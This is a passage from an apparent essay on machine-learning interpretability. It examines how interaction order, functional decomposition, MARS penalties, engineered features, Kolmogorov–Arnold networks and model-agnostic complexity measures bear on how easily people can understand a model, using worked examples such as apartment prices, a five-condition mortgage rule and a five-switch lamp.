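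Smooth methods have the opposite weakness, as the PF ratio shows. In tests where the true curves were known, each method tended to do best when those curves came from its own kind of model. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based methods overall, partly because good accuracy in spline models was a less reliable sign that their curves were correct. Caruana, a co-author, helped develop the main tree-based method they tested.

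Models may not need irregular shapes to be accurate. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues this about terms for pairs of features, whose learned shapes are often too irregular to check against expert knowledge. On six datasets, models that allowed only simple, single-peaked shapes for these terms were about as accurate as standard additive models.

A doctor who wants to learn about her patients from a curve needs to know which of two equally accurate curves is closer to the truth, even though the answer doesn't affect functional interpretability. She has good reason to believe in the drop at 332, because the missing measurements explain it, but she would need similar outside evidence before concluding that treatment causes the dips in blood pressure risk.

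## How much does the order of interactions matter?

Linear and additive models contain no interactions, but most other models do. Räz says that both the "degree and complexity" of interactions matter. The degree, or order, of an interaction is the number of features that act jointly. Psychologists have found that people struggle to read interactions of order four and five from graphs. But a decision tree with five questions can contain an interaction of order five and still be easy to follow, so order alone can't explain how hard a model is to interpret.

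### A difference of differences

The simplest interactions fit in a two-by-two table. The toy tree for apartment prices gives this one:

| | Up to 3 km from the centre | More than 3 km |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 70 m² | 230,000 | 170,000 |
| More than 70 m² | 320,000 | 320,000 |

A central location adds 60,000 to the price of a small apartment and nothing to the price of a large one. The interaction between location and floor area is the difference between these two effects, 60,000. We get the same number if we start with floor area, because a large apartment costs 90,000 more than a small one near the centre and 150,000 more further out. In the linear model, this calculation always gives zero, because an extra kilometre subtracts 5,000 from the price of every apartment. The interaction also depends on the scale of the output. If a lift adds 10% to any price, it interacts with floor area when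 the output is the price in euros, but not when it is the logarithm of that price.

An interaction of order three is a difference between two interactions of order two. In an example from XYZ Homework's online statistics textbook, people forget more over a week if they studied the material once than if they studied it twice, which is an interaction between delay and repetition. There is also a three-way interaction if repetition reduces forgetting by a different amount for material they heard than for material they saw. With yes/no features, each further order doubles the number of feature combinations, so an interaction of order three involves 8 numbers and one of order five involves 32.

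### Splitting a function into terms

Functional decomposition extends this idea to a whole model. It writes the predictor function as

f(X) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼₖ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ) + …

with a constant, one term for each feature, one for each pair, one for each triple, and so on. Ten features allow 45 pairs and 120 triples. They allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 terms in all besides the constant, because each feature can be in or out of a group. With 20 features, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million terms.

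Many of these terms may be zero, and the form of a model can rule them out in advance. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) gives the example of a sum of two trees, one of which splits on two features and the other on three different ones. No term can combine features from both trees. This leaves at most 3 + 7 = 10 terms besides the constant, compared with 31 for an arbitrary function of five features.

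The formula alone doesn't determine the terms. We could move 10,000 from the constant to the curve for floor area, or move part of that curve into a pairwise term, without changing any prediction. Researchers therefore add a condition. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025), for example, requires every term to average to zero over each of its own features, whatever the values of its other features. Exactly one decomposition meets this condition for a given distribution of each feature.

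Suppose half of all apartments are large, half are near the centre, and the two properties are independent. The toy tree then predicts an average price of 260,000. Small apartments average 200,000 and large ones 320,000, so the term for floor area is −60,000 or +60,000. The term for distance is +15,000 near the centre and −15,000 further out. For a small central apartment, the average and these two terms add up to 215,000, but the tree predicts 230,000, so the pairwise term must be +15,000. It is also +15,000 for a large apartment further out, and −15,000 for the other two kinds.

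These numbers change with the apartments in the data, even if the tree stays the same. If four in five apartments are small, the distance term grows to ±24,000, while the pairwise term shrinks to ±6,000 for small apartments and grows to ±24,000 for large ones. The difference of differences is still 60,000. So two people who agree on every prediction can still disagree about how much of the function consists of interactions.

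When features are correlated, as when larger apartments tend to be farther from the city center, researchers often use a condition called hierarchical orthogonality, which requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) explains that this gives a unique decomposition that leaves as little variance as possible to the higher-order terms. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) adds that the decomposition is unique only under mild conditions on how the features vary together. For instance, if one feature were always an exact copy of another, the same effect could be assigned to either one.

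Hiabu and colleagues chose a different condition, which links the terms to a common version of the Shapley value. They illustrate it with the function X₁ + X₂ + 2X₁X₂, where both features have mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is 0.3. For the input X₁ = 1 and X₂ = −0.7, the first feature's Shapley value is exactly zero because its own term contributes +0.4 and its half of the interaction contributes −0.4. The decomposition gives both numbers, so a reader can see that the feature matters even though its Shapley value is zero.

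### People reading graphs

The most direct evidence that order matters comes from psychology. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and colleagues showed bar graphs of fictitious data on everyday topics to 30 academics and graduate students who had experience with this type of data. Participants had to choose the description that matched the graph. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* describes a two-way interaction in such a graph as a change in bar height that differs between two conditions. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and more strongly for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. Further variables could alter that difference.

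Every variable had two values, and the researchers tried to vary the order while keeping the amount of material the same. They compared one three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions, since both take eight bars, and one four-way interaction with two three-way ones. People were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with a five-way interaction. Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process. According to a press release from the University of Queensland (2005), participants also became less confident as the interactions became more complex, and an overloaded worker may simplify a task and ignore part of what matters.

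Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave a similar task to 86 students, with interactions up to order four. Half the students had first completed analogies and half had judged them. Which of these they did affected their speed but did not significantly affect their accuracy, so the table combines the two groups. Each student answered two problems of each kind, and each problem had four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

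| Problem | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 92% | 24 s |
| One three-way interaction | 84% | 36 s |
| Two three-way interactions | 84% | 52 s |
| One four-way interaction | 72% | 65 s |

In both comparisons with equal numbers of bars, the higher order made correct answers significantly less likely, so the extra difficulty doesn't come only from having more bars to look at. Doubling the number of three-way interactions seems to have slowed the students down without making them less accurate, although they did the longer problems later, after more practice.

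The limit of four found in these experiments applies to variables that a reader must consider together, not to all the features in a model. Both teams chose statistical interactions because people can't easily split them into smaller tasks. Du and Sun write that people normally reduce the load by treating several things as one or by working through a problem in steps. A reader can consider each weight in a ten-feature linear model separately, so the limit doesn't apply. It may not apply to a high-order interaction either, if the model's form allows the reader to work through it in steps.

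### Stopping at pairs

A heat map can show a pairwise term, with floor area on one axis, distance on the other, and colour for the amount added to the price. It has no axis for a third feature, so a three-way term needs several maps, for example one for each of five building ages. The three-way interaction consists of the differences between these maps, so the reader has to compare all five to see it. Ten features form 120 triples, which would take 600 maps at five per triple.

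Hiabu and colleagues write that a global interpretation is arguably feasible only if a function is made up of low-dimensional structures. One way to guarantee this is to allow no terms beyond pairs. In 2013, Lou and colleagues extended additive models by adding the relevant pairwise terms, as *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) recounts. Their method first fits a curve for each feature, then ranks the pairs by how well each explains the remaining errors and adds the best ones. Explainable Boosting Machines, a widely used version, build the curves and the heat maps for pairs from many small trees. With ten features, a model with every pair has 55 plots to read, while one with five selected pairs has 15.

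MARS can also stop at pairs, because the developer sets the highest order in advance. It builds interactions by multiplying bent lines, as in

100 × (floor area − 50)₊ × (5 − distance)₊

where the plus sign means that negative results count as zero. This term adds 100 × 20 × 3 = 6,000 to the price of an apartment of 70 m² that lies 2 km out. It adds nothing to apartments below 50 m² or more than 5 km from the centre. Räz points out that we can collect all the terms with the same features and see which features enter additively and which enter in pairs.

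This list can be misleading, however, because a pairwise term may contain effects of single features. Suppose the apartments in the data lie evenly between 0 and 10 km from the centre, whatever their size. The second bracket then averages 1.25, so each square metre above 50 adds 125 to the price on average, even if floor area appears nowhere else in the model. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* gives an algorithm that recovers the unique terms. For this product, it moves the averages over distance into the curve for floor area and the averages over floor area into the curve for distance, leaving only the remainder as an interaction. Without this step, two equivalent models can have very different heat maps.

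Limiting a model to pairwise interactions makes it less accurate only if higher-order interactions matter. When features are independent, the terms of the decomposition are uncorrelated, so the best pairwise model misses exactly the variance in the terms of order three and above. On some data, that variance seems to be very small. In the comparison by Chang and colleagues, for example, an additive model predicted deaths from pneumonia slightly better than a random forest, which can represent high-order interactions. But that result is specific to one dataset, and for some functions the best pairwise model explains none of the variance.

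### All five conditions

Räz argues that a model can be interpretable even when its interactions go beyond pairs, although a term of order three can't be drawn on a single flat map. Even fairly small trees can contain high-order interactions, and people can still understand them because these interactions are very simple sequences of yes/no decisions.

Suppose a bank grants a mortgage only if an applicant meets all five of its conditions, such as a steady income and a large enough deposit. A decision tree for this rule checks one condition after another. Failing any check leads straight to a refusal, and passing all five leads to a mortgage. The tree has five checks and six leaves.

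To decompose the rule, let the output be 1 for a mortgage and 0 for a refusal, and let zᵢ be 1 if condition i holds and −1 if it doesn't. The expression (1 + zᵢ)/2 is then 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the rule is

f = (1 + z₁)/2 × (1 + z₂)/2 × (1 + z₃)/2 × (1 + z₄)/2 × (1 + z₅)/2

Multiplying out the brackets gives

f = (1 + z₁ + … + z₅ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅) / 32

which has 32 terms, one for each possible group of conditions and one for the constant. If the conditions are independent and each holds for half of the applicants, every term except the constant averages to zero over each of its conditions. This is therefore the functional decomposition. Its 31 varying terms all have the same variance, and only five of them concern a single condition. The other 26 are interactions, so interactions account for 26/31, or 84%, of the rule's variance.

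A model limited to pairs would capture 15/31 of the variance and miss more than half. But the loss depends heavily on the applicants:

| Order | Number of terms | Share of variance if each condition holds for 50% | Share if each holds for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 16% | 80% |
| 2 | 10 | 32% | 18% |
| 3 | 10 | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | 5 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 3% | less than 0.01% |

If 90% of applicants meet each condition, a pairwise model leaves only about 2% of the variance unexplained. The bank's rule is the same in both columns and would be equally easy for a reader to follow, so the share of variance in interactions is a poor guide to how well she can understand the function.

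The rule also shows why Halford's limit doesn't apply to every interaction of order five. An applicant who fails the first condition is refused whatever her other answers are, so a reader can stop there. As long as the conditions hold, the reader needs to remember only that none has failed so far. Even a graph with 32 bars would probably be easy to read, since 31 of them would have zero height.

### Five switches

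Now take a lamp with five switches, which is on when an odd number of them are up. This is a larger version of the usual stairway lamp with one switch at the top and another at the bottom. If zᵢ is 1 when switch i is up and −1 when it is down, and the output is 1 when the lamp is on, the rule is

f = 1/2 + (z₁ × z₂ × z₃ × z₄ × z₅)/2

If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the others, this is already the functional decomposition, with a constant and a single term of order five. All five curves and all ten heat maps are flat, so a model limited to pairs can do no better than predict 1/2 every time.

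A decision tree for the lamp's rule, however, needs 32 leaves. If a path skipped a switch, flipping that switch would change the lamp but lead to the same leaf. Every path must therefore test all five switches, so each combination has its own leaf.

| | Mortgage | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Highest order | 5 | 5 |
| Terms besides the constant | 31 | 1 |
| Leaves in the smallest tree | 6 | 32 |

Both rules have the same order, but the mortgage rule is much simpler as a tree and the lamp's rule is much simpler as a formula. This supports Räz's conclusion that order doesn't determine interpretability. It also shows that his explanation is incomplete, because the lamp's tree consists of yes/no decisions too, but its 32 leaves make it tedious to read. The mortgage tree is easy to read because most of its paths end early, not just because each step is a yes/no decision.

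The lamp is still easy to understand, even though its tree is large. A person can count the switches that are up and check whether the number is odd. If branches may merge, as in the decision diagrams that Barceló and colleagues studied, a diagram with nine questions is enough, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. The lamp also does well on the criterion of predicting the effect of a change, since flipping any switch always changes whether the lamp is on. By contrast, meeting one more of the bank's conditions changes the decision only if the other four already hold, which is true in one of their 16 combinations.

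### What order measures

Order is the number of features a reader has to consider together to understand one term. It determines whether she can see the term on a single map and, for yes/no features, how many entries its table has. Order should be a good guide to a term's difficulty when the term has no pattern that simplifies it, and the experiments with bar graphs support this.

But the order of interactions doesn't measure how many other features a feature's effect depends on. In a model with ten features and all 45 pairs, the effect of floor area can depend on nine other features, although no interaction goes beyond order two. In the mortgage rule, the effect of each condition depends on only four others. A reader of the pairwise model can make nine separate adjustments and add them up, but she probably wouldn't find that easier than checking four conditions.

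Order also doesn't distinguish a regular pattern from an arbitrary one. Five yes/no features have 32 combinations, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, rules that assign a yes or a no to each combination. With all combinations equally likely, about 86% of these rules contain an interaction of order five. A person can learn some of them, including the rules for the mortgage and the lamp, from a single sentence, but could learn a great many others only by memorizing the answer for each combination.

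## How do the dimensions trade off against one another?

Developers often make a model simpler on one of Räz's four dimensions by making it more complicated on another. His main example compares additive models with MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines), which builds formulas from bent straight lines and their products. MARS also penalizes complexity numerically, so we can check which formulas are simple by its measure. In principle, sums and curves of one variable can even replace every interaction, although the curves may be impossible to read.

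### How MARS builds a model

Friedman (1990), in *Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines*, developed MARS from the procedure that grows decision trees. In a tree, every split on a new feature adds that feature to the descriptions of the resulting regions. Trees are therefore a clumsy way to express a plain sum of many effects, as the majority vote showed. Friedman replaced the sudden jump at each split with a bend, kept the term being split in the model alongside the two new ones, and allowed each feature to appear only once in a product.

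The bends come from pairs of hinge functions. For floor area with a bend, or knot, at 50 m², the pair is

(floor area − 50)₊ and (50 − floor area)₊

where the plus sign again turns negative results into zero. An apartment of 70 m² gets the values 20 and 0, and one of 40 m² gets 0 and 10. Since each hinge has its own weight, the model can have one slope below 50 m² and another above it.

The model starts as a constant. At each step, the computer tries every feature, with the values in the data as possible knots, and multiplies each pair of hinges by a term already in the model. It refits all the weights each time and keeps the pair that reduces the error most. The first pair can only multiply the constant, so it involves one feature. Suppose this is the pair for floor area above. At the second step, the computer may multiply a pair for distance by (floor area − 50)₊, which adds two products:

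(floor area − 50)₊ × (5 − distance)₊ and (floor area − 50)₊ × (distance − 5)₊

At the third step, it may return to the constant and add a pair for distance alone, with a knot at 3 km. The model then has seven terms.

The search can only build a product of three features from a product of two, so it relies on interactions also having effects at lower orders. Friedman thought that they nearly always do. The lamp with five switches is an exception, because no switch has any effect on average, which leaves the search with no good basis for choosing a first pair.

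This stage deliberately produces too many terms. Friedman suggests about twice as many as the best model needs. The computer then removes terms one at a time, always the one whose loss harms the fit least, until only the constant remains. It chooses among the resulting models by a score called generalized cross-validation. Finally, it groups the surviving terms by the features they contain. With prices in thousands of euros, the result might be:

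| Features | Terms |
|---|---|
| None | 150 |
| Floor area | 4 × (floor area − 50)₊ − 3 × (50 − floor area)₊ |
| Distance | −6 × (distance − 3)₊ |
| Floor area and distance | 0.1 × (floor area − 50)₊ × (5 − distance)₊ |

An apartment of 70 m² that lies 2 km out costs 150 + 80 + 0 + 6 = 236, or €236,000.

Milborrow (2021) warns in *Notes on the earth package*, a guide to a free version of MARS, that slightly different data can lead to different terms and knots with similar scores. Even the same program can produce a different model when compiled for another type of computer. Two readers might then study different formulas that predict about equally well.

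### Curves or interactions

Additive models exclude all interactions but can fit curves of almost any shape to each variable, while MARS can include interactions but builds its functions from straight pieces. Räz concludes that choosing between them means trading interactions against nonlinearity in single variables.

Suppose each square metre is worth €6,000 in the centre and €400 less for every kilometre further out. An additive model, whatever curves it uses, must give an extra square metre the same value everywhere, although its true value is €6,000 in the centre and €2,000 at 10 km. MARS can represent the pattern with a few hinge functions and a product.

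The additive model has the advantage when the curve is smooth. The medical example has a shallow U, 0.01 × (age − 55)² for ages 20 to 90. If we approximate it with straight lines that span equal age ranges and join at points on the curve, the error is up to 3.1 points with two lines and up to 0.5 with five. A reader of the five-line version has to remember five slopes and four ages, but could describe the original curve in one sentence. Restricting a model to simple pieces can therefore make the whole model larger.

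Friedman and Silverman (1989) faced this choice in *Flexible Parsimonious Smoothing and Additive Modeling*, which describes a forerunner of MARS. They offered a version with rounded corners, which they called "more cosmetically appealing, if less interpretable". Their judgement agrees with Räz's, but they didn't test it on readers.

The two kinds of model can also differ in input size. Räz points out that MARS selects features as it grows, while automatic backfitting fits a curve for every feature. A developer can also limit MARS to order one, which gives an additive model made of bent lines. It has no interactions and only simple curves, so it avoids the trade-off, but it may predict badly. The dimensions trade off against one another because developers also want accuracy.

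### A price for terms and knots

A model with more terms fits past sales better, partly by fitting their accidents. One remedy is cross-validation, in which the computer leaves out one sale at a time, refits the model and predicts the missing price. Generalized cross-validation approximates this without refitting. Up to a constant factor, it is

GCV = (sum of squared errors) / (1 − M/N)²

where N is the number of past sales and M is the effective number of parameters. In the textbook version that Räz follows,

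M = r + cK

where r is the number of terms, K is the number of knots, and c is usually 3. The computer chooses the model with the lowest GCV.

The two models below both have M = 16 at the usual setting.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | A constant and both hinges for floor area, distance and building age | A constant, (floor area − 100)₊, (20 − age)₊ and (floor area − 50)₊ × (5 − distance)₊ |
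| Number of terms, r | 7 | 4 |
| Number of knots, K | 3 | 4 |
| Highest interaction order | 1 | 2 |
| M if c = 2 | 13 | 12 |
| M if c = 3 | 16 | 16 |
| M if c = 4 | 19 | 20 |

With 100 past sales, M = 16 multiplies each model's squared error by 1/0.84², or about 1.42. If the two models fit the sales equally well, they tie, but B would score better at c = 2 and A would score better at c = 4.

Räz concludes that simplicity in MARS is a sum of two "parameters of simplicity", one from the linear paradigm and one from trees. The constant c sets the trade-off between them, with one knot counting as much as c terms. Räz finds no theoretical justification for any particular value of c and calls the choice pragmatic.

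M includes no separate penalty for interactions, the difference that matters most in his comparison with additive models. A product of two hinges counts as one term, just as a single hinge does. The two knots in Model B's product increase M, but two knots in separate curves would increase it by the same amount if the number of terms stayed the same.

The trade-off also depends on which version of the formula we use. Wang, Zhao and Fan (2023), in *Degrees of Freedom*, point out that Friedman added c for each term other than the constant, not for each knot. Model A then has M = 7 + 3 × 6 = 25, and model B has M = 4 + 3 × 3 = 13. Two programs for fitting MARS take the number of knots to be (r − 1)/2, which gives M = 16 for model A and M = 8.5 for model B. In both versions, M depends only on the number of terms, provided that none is redundant. A higher c therefore penalizes large models more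 heavily, but does not trade one kind of simplicity against another. Räz's observation holds for the textbook formula, but not for Friedman's.

### What the statistical argument settles

The penalty c accounts for MARS's search for knots. If a developer fixes the knots before looking at any prices, only the weights adapt to the data, and counting the weights is enough. But MARS tries many knots and keeps the one that works best on past sales, which gives it another way to fit chance patterns in those sales. For additive models, Friedman and Silverman had argued for c = 2, based on how much an extra knot should reduce the error on average. MARS also searches for the best term to multiply, so Friedman wanted a higher value. In his simulations the best value always lay between 2 and 4, and he called 3 "fairly effective, if somewhat crude".

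Wang and colleagues show how to measure a model's effective degrees of freedom, even when the fitting method involves a search. They generate random outcomes many times, refit the model each time, and calculate how closely each fitted value follows the noise in its own outcome. The total is the effective degrees of freedom. For a tree with one split, fitted to 100 observations, it was 5.7 when the computer could choose from one feature and 9.9 when it could choose from ten, although the tree had two leaves in both cases.

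For MARS, the usual values of c gave an M that did not match the measured degrees of freedom, either with or without interactions. When Wang and colleagues adjusted c to make the two match, predictions improved in simulations, especially with many features. So Räz is wrong to say that the choice of c has no theoretical justification, because statistical theory can provide a recommended value for a given dataset and method.

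But that value is chosen for prediction and has little to do with how easily people can read the model. A tree with one split is equally easy to read whether the computer searched one feature or ten. If the developer had ruled out interactions in advance, the usual penalty would be 2 and Model A would have M = 13, but its formula would be the same. With 1,000 past sales instead of 100, M = 16 raises the squared error by only 3% instead of 42%, but the extra sales don't make the formula easier to understand.

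Räz's point therefore still holds for interpretability, and developers have some freedom to act on it. In Friedman's simulations, accuracy hardly changed as c went from 2 to 4, so a developer who wants fewer knots can choose 4 and expect to lose little accuracy.

### Turning interactions into curves

Some interactions disappear on a logarithmic scale, like the one between floor area and a lift that adds 10% to any price. If a model multiplies floor area by a price per square metre, taking logarithms turns the whole product into a sum:

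log(price) = log(floor area) + log(price per m²)

This is an additive model with two curves and no interaction. It makes percentage changes easy to work out, because 10% more floor area always adds 10% to the price. But to find out what ten extra square metres cost in euros, a buyer has to undo the logarithm, and the answer again depends on the price per square metre.

The method works only for positive numbers, and it can create interactions as well as remove them. If a parking space adds €20,000 to any price, its effect is additive in euros, but on the logarithmic scale it interacts with everything else, because it adds 20% to an apartment worth €100,000 and 5% to one worth €400,000. A model that contains both the product and the parking space has an interaction on either scale.

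Another method keeps the output in euros and changes the inputs. For any two numbers,

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

because the first square contains +2xy, the second contains −2xy, and everything else cancels. With 60 m² at €4,000 per square metre, counted in thousands, we get (64² − 56²)/4 = (4,096 − 3,136)/4 = 240, or €240,000. If x + y and x − y are the features, the model is a sum of two parabolas, again with no interaction.

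Hardly anyone would find this easier to understand than a multiplication. The sum of a floor area and a price per square metre has no meaning, and the effect of a change is harder to see. Going from 60 to 61 m² increases the first square by 129 and the second by 113, and a quarter of the difference between these increases is 4. The reader has to combine two curved effects to find that an extra square metre is always worth €4,000 at this rate. Longer products are even harder to follow, because the corresponding identities need four cubes for a product of three numbers and sixteen fifth powers for a product of five.

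The exchange can also make a model easier to interpret. In the lamp example, we can replace the five switches with the number that are up. The interaction of order five becomes a function of this count alone, and its output alternates between 0 and 1 as the count increases. The mortgage rule can likewise be written as a function of the number of conditions an applicant meets, with a single jump at five. Both counts are easy to understand, unlike x − y in the apartment example.

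Friedman describes a general method of this kind, projection pursuit, which adds up curves that are each a function of a weighted sum of the features. With enough curves, it can represent any smooth function. He considers the result useful when there are few curves but difficult to interpret when there are many, and notes that it is hard to separate additive effects from interactions.

### The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

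In the 1950s, Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that addition is the only operation on several variables that we need. Every continuous function of n features, each between 0 and 1, has the form

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ Φ_q(φ_q,₁(x₁) + … + φ_q,ₙ(xₙ))

where the sum runs over q = 0, 1, …, 2n, and every Φ and φ is a continuous function of one variable. Two features need at most ten inner curves (φ) and five outer ones (Φ). For ten features, the formula has 210 inner curves and 21 outer ones.

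The theorem's curves can be extremely irregular, even though they seem to reduce every interaction to one-variable nonlinearity. A rough version of the idea, which keeps only the first decimal digit of each of two features, shows why. For x₁ = 0.37 and x₂ = 0.82, the inner functions return 3 and 0.8, which add up to 3.8. This sum records both digits, so an outer function can assign it the value of f near that point.

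If f is the product x₁x₂, the outer function is 0 at 3.0, rises to 0.27 at 3.9 and drops back to 0 at 4.0, because x₁ has moved to the next digit and x₂ has returned to zero. Its graph is a sawtooth with nine teeth. With two digits of each feature it has 99 teeth, although the product itself is smooth. The actual proof uses several overlapping grids to avoid the jumps and refines them indefinitely to make the formula exact. Its inner curves therefore have steps within steps at every scale, and no reader could describe or remember them.

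Better constructions can't always avoid this. Anatoli Vitushkin proved that some smooth functions of two variables can't be built from addition and equally smooth functions of one variable. Others can, such as the product of two variables, which needs only two parabolas. The theorem guarantees that suitable curves exist for every continuous function, but not that people can understand them.

Ziming Liu and co-authors introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks in 2024. Each connection in such a network carries a learned curve, and each node adds up what it receives. The approach relies on the hope that these curves are smooth for many functions of scientific interest. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem needs only two layers of curves, but Liu and co-authors allow more because extra layers may keep the curves smooth. They claimed that these networks are easier to interpret than ordinary neural networks.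 A person can look at each curve, remove those that hardly matter, and replace others with familiar functions such as squares and logarithms.

One of their examples was multiplication. The trained network contained straight lines and parabolas, and it computed xy from the squares of x, y and x + y. The researchers could explain this because they recognized the identity

2xy = (x + y)² − x² − y²

Someone could look at these simple curves without recognizing that together they amount to a product. Curves in later layers are also harder to read than those in an additive model because their inputs are sums of earlier curves, so the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others. To make the network easier to read, Liu and other co-authors later put interactions back in by adding nodes that multiply, which can represent a product directly.

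### Fewer inputs, harder inputs

Sums such as x + y are engineered features, which developers compute from the original features. Räz reports Lipton's objection that linear models often need engineered features to match the accuracy of more complex models, and that this can make the linear models less interpretable. He sets the objection aside on the grounds that it concerns how a model relates to the world. But engineered features also affect how well a person can understand the function, because the person has to know how they depend on the original features.

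Body mass index, a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, is a successful engineered feature. A rule that flags patients with an index above 30 has one feature and one cut-off. A tree that uses weight and height separately can only approximate this rule. With ten 5 cm height bands from 1.50 to 2.00 m, the tree needs 20 leaves, and its weight limits are still off by up to 3 kg. A doctor who knows the index will find the rule much easier than the tree. But a patient who is 1.70 m tall and wants to know her own weight limit has to calculate 30 × 1.70², which is about 87 kg.

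Other engineered features hide most of the model. Suppose that a computer condenses 200 facts about each apartment into a quality score, using 200 weights, and that

price = 50,000 + 2,000 × score

This formula has one input and two parameters, but a reader can't tell from it how a new kitchen affects the price without going back to the 200 weights. In the extreme case, a developer could call the output of any neural network a feature and use the model "price = feature". This model would be linear, with one input, one weight and no interactions, but a reader would learn nothing from it about how the price depends on the apartment.

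The same trick turns a decision tree into a linear model. If "lies in region 1", "lies in region 2" and "lies in region 3" count as features, the toy tree is a weighted sum of three yes/no inputs. Räz rules this out in a footnote by assuming that a tree's inputs are the original features, before any splitting. If we extend this assumption to all models, the definition of every engineered feature counts as part of the model, as it did for the loops and strokes in handwritten digits. This adds 200 weights for the quality score, but only a square and a division for body mass index.

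Even so, a definition adds less difficulty if the reader already knows it, which was not possible with the invented names in the alien experiments. An engineered feature can therefore make a model easier for a doctor to understand but harder for her patient.

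## Can the dimensions be combined into one score?

With a single interpretability score, a developer choosing between curves and interactions could pick the model with the better total. Such a score requires a way to measure each dimension on any kind of model, and a weight for each dimension. Researchers have made progress on measurement, but most either leave the weights to the user or choose them without testing them on people.

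### Measures that work for any model

*Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) proposed three measures that need only a model's predictions, so they work for a tree, a formula or a neural network.

The first measure is the number of features the model uses. The computer takes a sample of apartments from the data, replaces one feature's value in each with the value from another apartment, and counts the feature as used if any prediction changes. For decision trees that predicted Boston house prices, the count was off by 0.28 features on average with a sample of 10 houses and exactly right with a sample of 500.

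The second is main effect complexity, which concerns one-variable nonlinearity. For each feature, the computer draws a curve of accumulated local effects. It divides the feature's range into narrow bands, works out how much the prediction changes on average across each band for the apartments near it, and adds up these changes from left to right. It then replaces the curve with as few straight segments as it can while still capturing 95% of the curve's variance. The complexity of feature j is

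MECⱼ = (number of segments) + (number of segments with a non-zero slope) − 1

A straight line scores 1, and a curve with five sloping segments scores 9. A step with a single jump also scores 1, because it consists of two flat segments. For the whole model, the measure is a weighted average,

MEC = Σ VⱼMECⱼ / Σ Vⱼ

where Vⱼ is the variance of the feature's curve, so the features that move the prediction most count most.

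The third measure is interaction strength:

IAS = Σ (f(x) − f₁(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f₀)²

Here f₀ is the average prediction, f₁ is that average plus all the one-feature curves, and the sums run over the data. The result is 0 for an additive model. For the bank's mortgage rule, it is the share of the variance in predictions that comes from interactions, so the same rule can score differently for different applicants. The lamp scores 1 whether it has two switches or five, because the measure combines interactions of every order. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

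They also acknowledge that their measures leave out a model's structure, such as whether it can take the form of a small tree. On superconductor data, a tree of depth 2, which has at most three splits, had an interaction strength of 0.22, close to the 0.25 of a random forest that used all 81 features. Yet most people could memorize the tree in a minute, which nobody could do with the forest. The estimates are also slightly inexact. On abalone data, a tree with a single feature got an interaction strength of 0.02, when the correct value is 0 because one feature has nothing to interact with.

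Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, replaced the last two measures with counts. For a dataset with p features, they calculate

- NF = (features used) / p
- NI = (pairs of features that interact) / (p(p − 1)/2)
- NNM = (features with a non-monotone effect) / p

Two features interact if we can't write the model as the sum of a function that doesn't use the first feature and a function that doesn't use the second. To penalize higher-order interactions, the count also includes pairs of features linked by a chain of interactions. If floor area interacts with distance, and distance with building age, then floor area and building age count as a third pair. Five features linked in a chain make 10 pairs instead of 4.

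Unlike interaction strength, these counts don't depend on who applies for a mortgage. They also distinguish the mortgage rule from the lamp. Both use all their features, and every pair interacts. But meeting one more condition never hurts an applicant, while flipping a switch up can turn the lamp on or off, so the mortgage rule has no non-monotone features and the lamp has five. However, a negligible interaction counts as much as a large one. Schneider and colleagues concede that a model with low counts can still be complex. For example, a curve with 200 uneven steps is monotone if every step goes up.

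Neither group measured model size or tested its measures on people. Molnar and colleagues argue instead that simpler models make the usual plots shorter and more reliable. An average curve can badly misrepresent individual cases when interactions are strong, because a feature may raise the prediction for some cases and lower it for others.

### Why researchers report sets of models

Each group looked for Pareto optimal models, those that no other model dominates, rather than adding its three measures into a total. Both included prediction error among the quantities to minimize.

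Molnar and colleagues searched for models that predict the quality of 4,870 white wines on a scale from 0 to 10. The search covered six kinds of model with many different settings and returned 27 undominated models. They describe four of them:

| Model | Average error | Features used | Main effect complexity | Interaction strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth up to 8 | 0.41 | 11 | 4.2 | 0.64 |
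| Boosted trees, depth up to 3 | 0.52 | 11 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Single decision tree | 0.59 | 4 | 2 | 0.2 |

Boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. A support vector machine can produce strongly curved functions, but the one in the table is practically linear. This machine is at least as simple as both boosted-tree models on every measure, so they stay in the set only because they are more accurate. If accuracy didn't count, a model that predicted the same quality for every wine would dominate all 27.

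Schneider and colleagues built a search method that evolves a population of models, along with the features each model may use, the groups within which features may interact, and the groups whose effects must be monotone. They compared it with four standard methods on 20 classification tasks, with ten runs on each. At least one of their models dominated the random forest in 81% of runs, the Explainable Boosting Machine in 46%, ordinary boosted trees in 40% and a sparse linear model in 30%. The four standard methods together never dominated the whole set of models found by the search.

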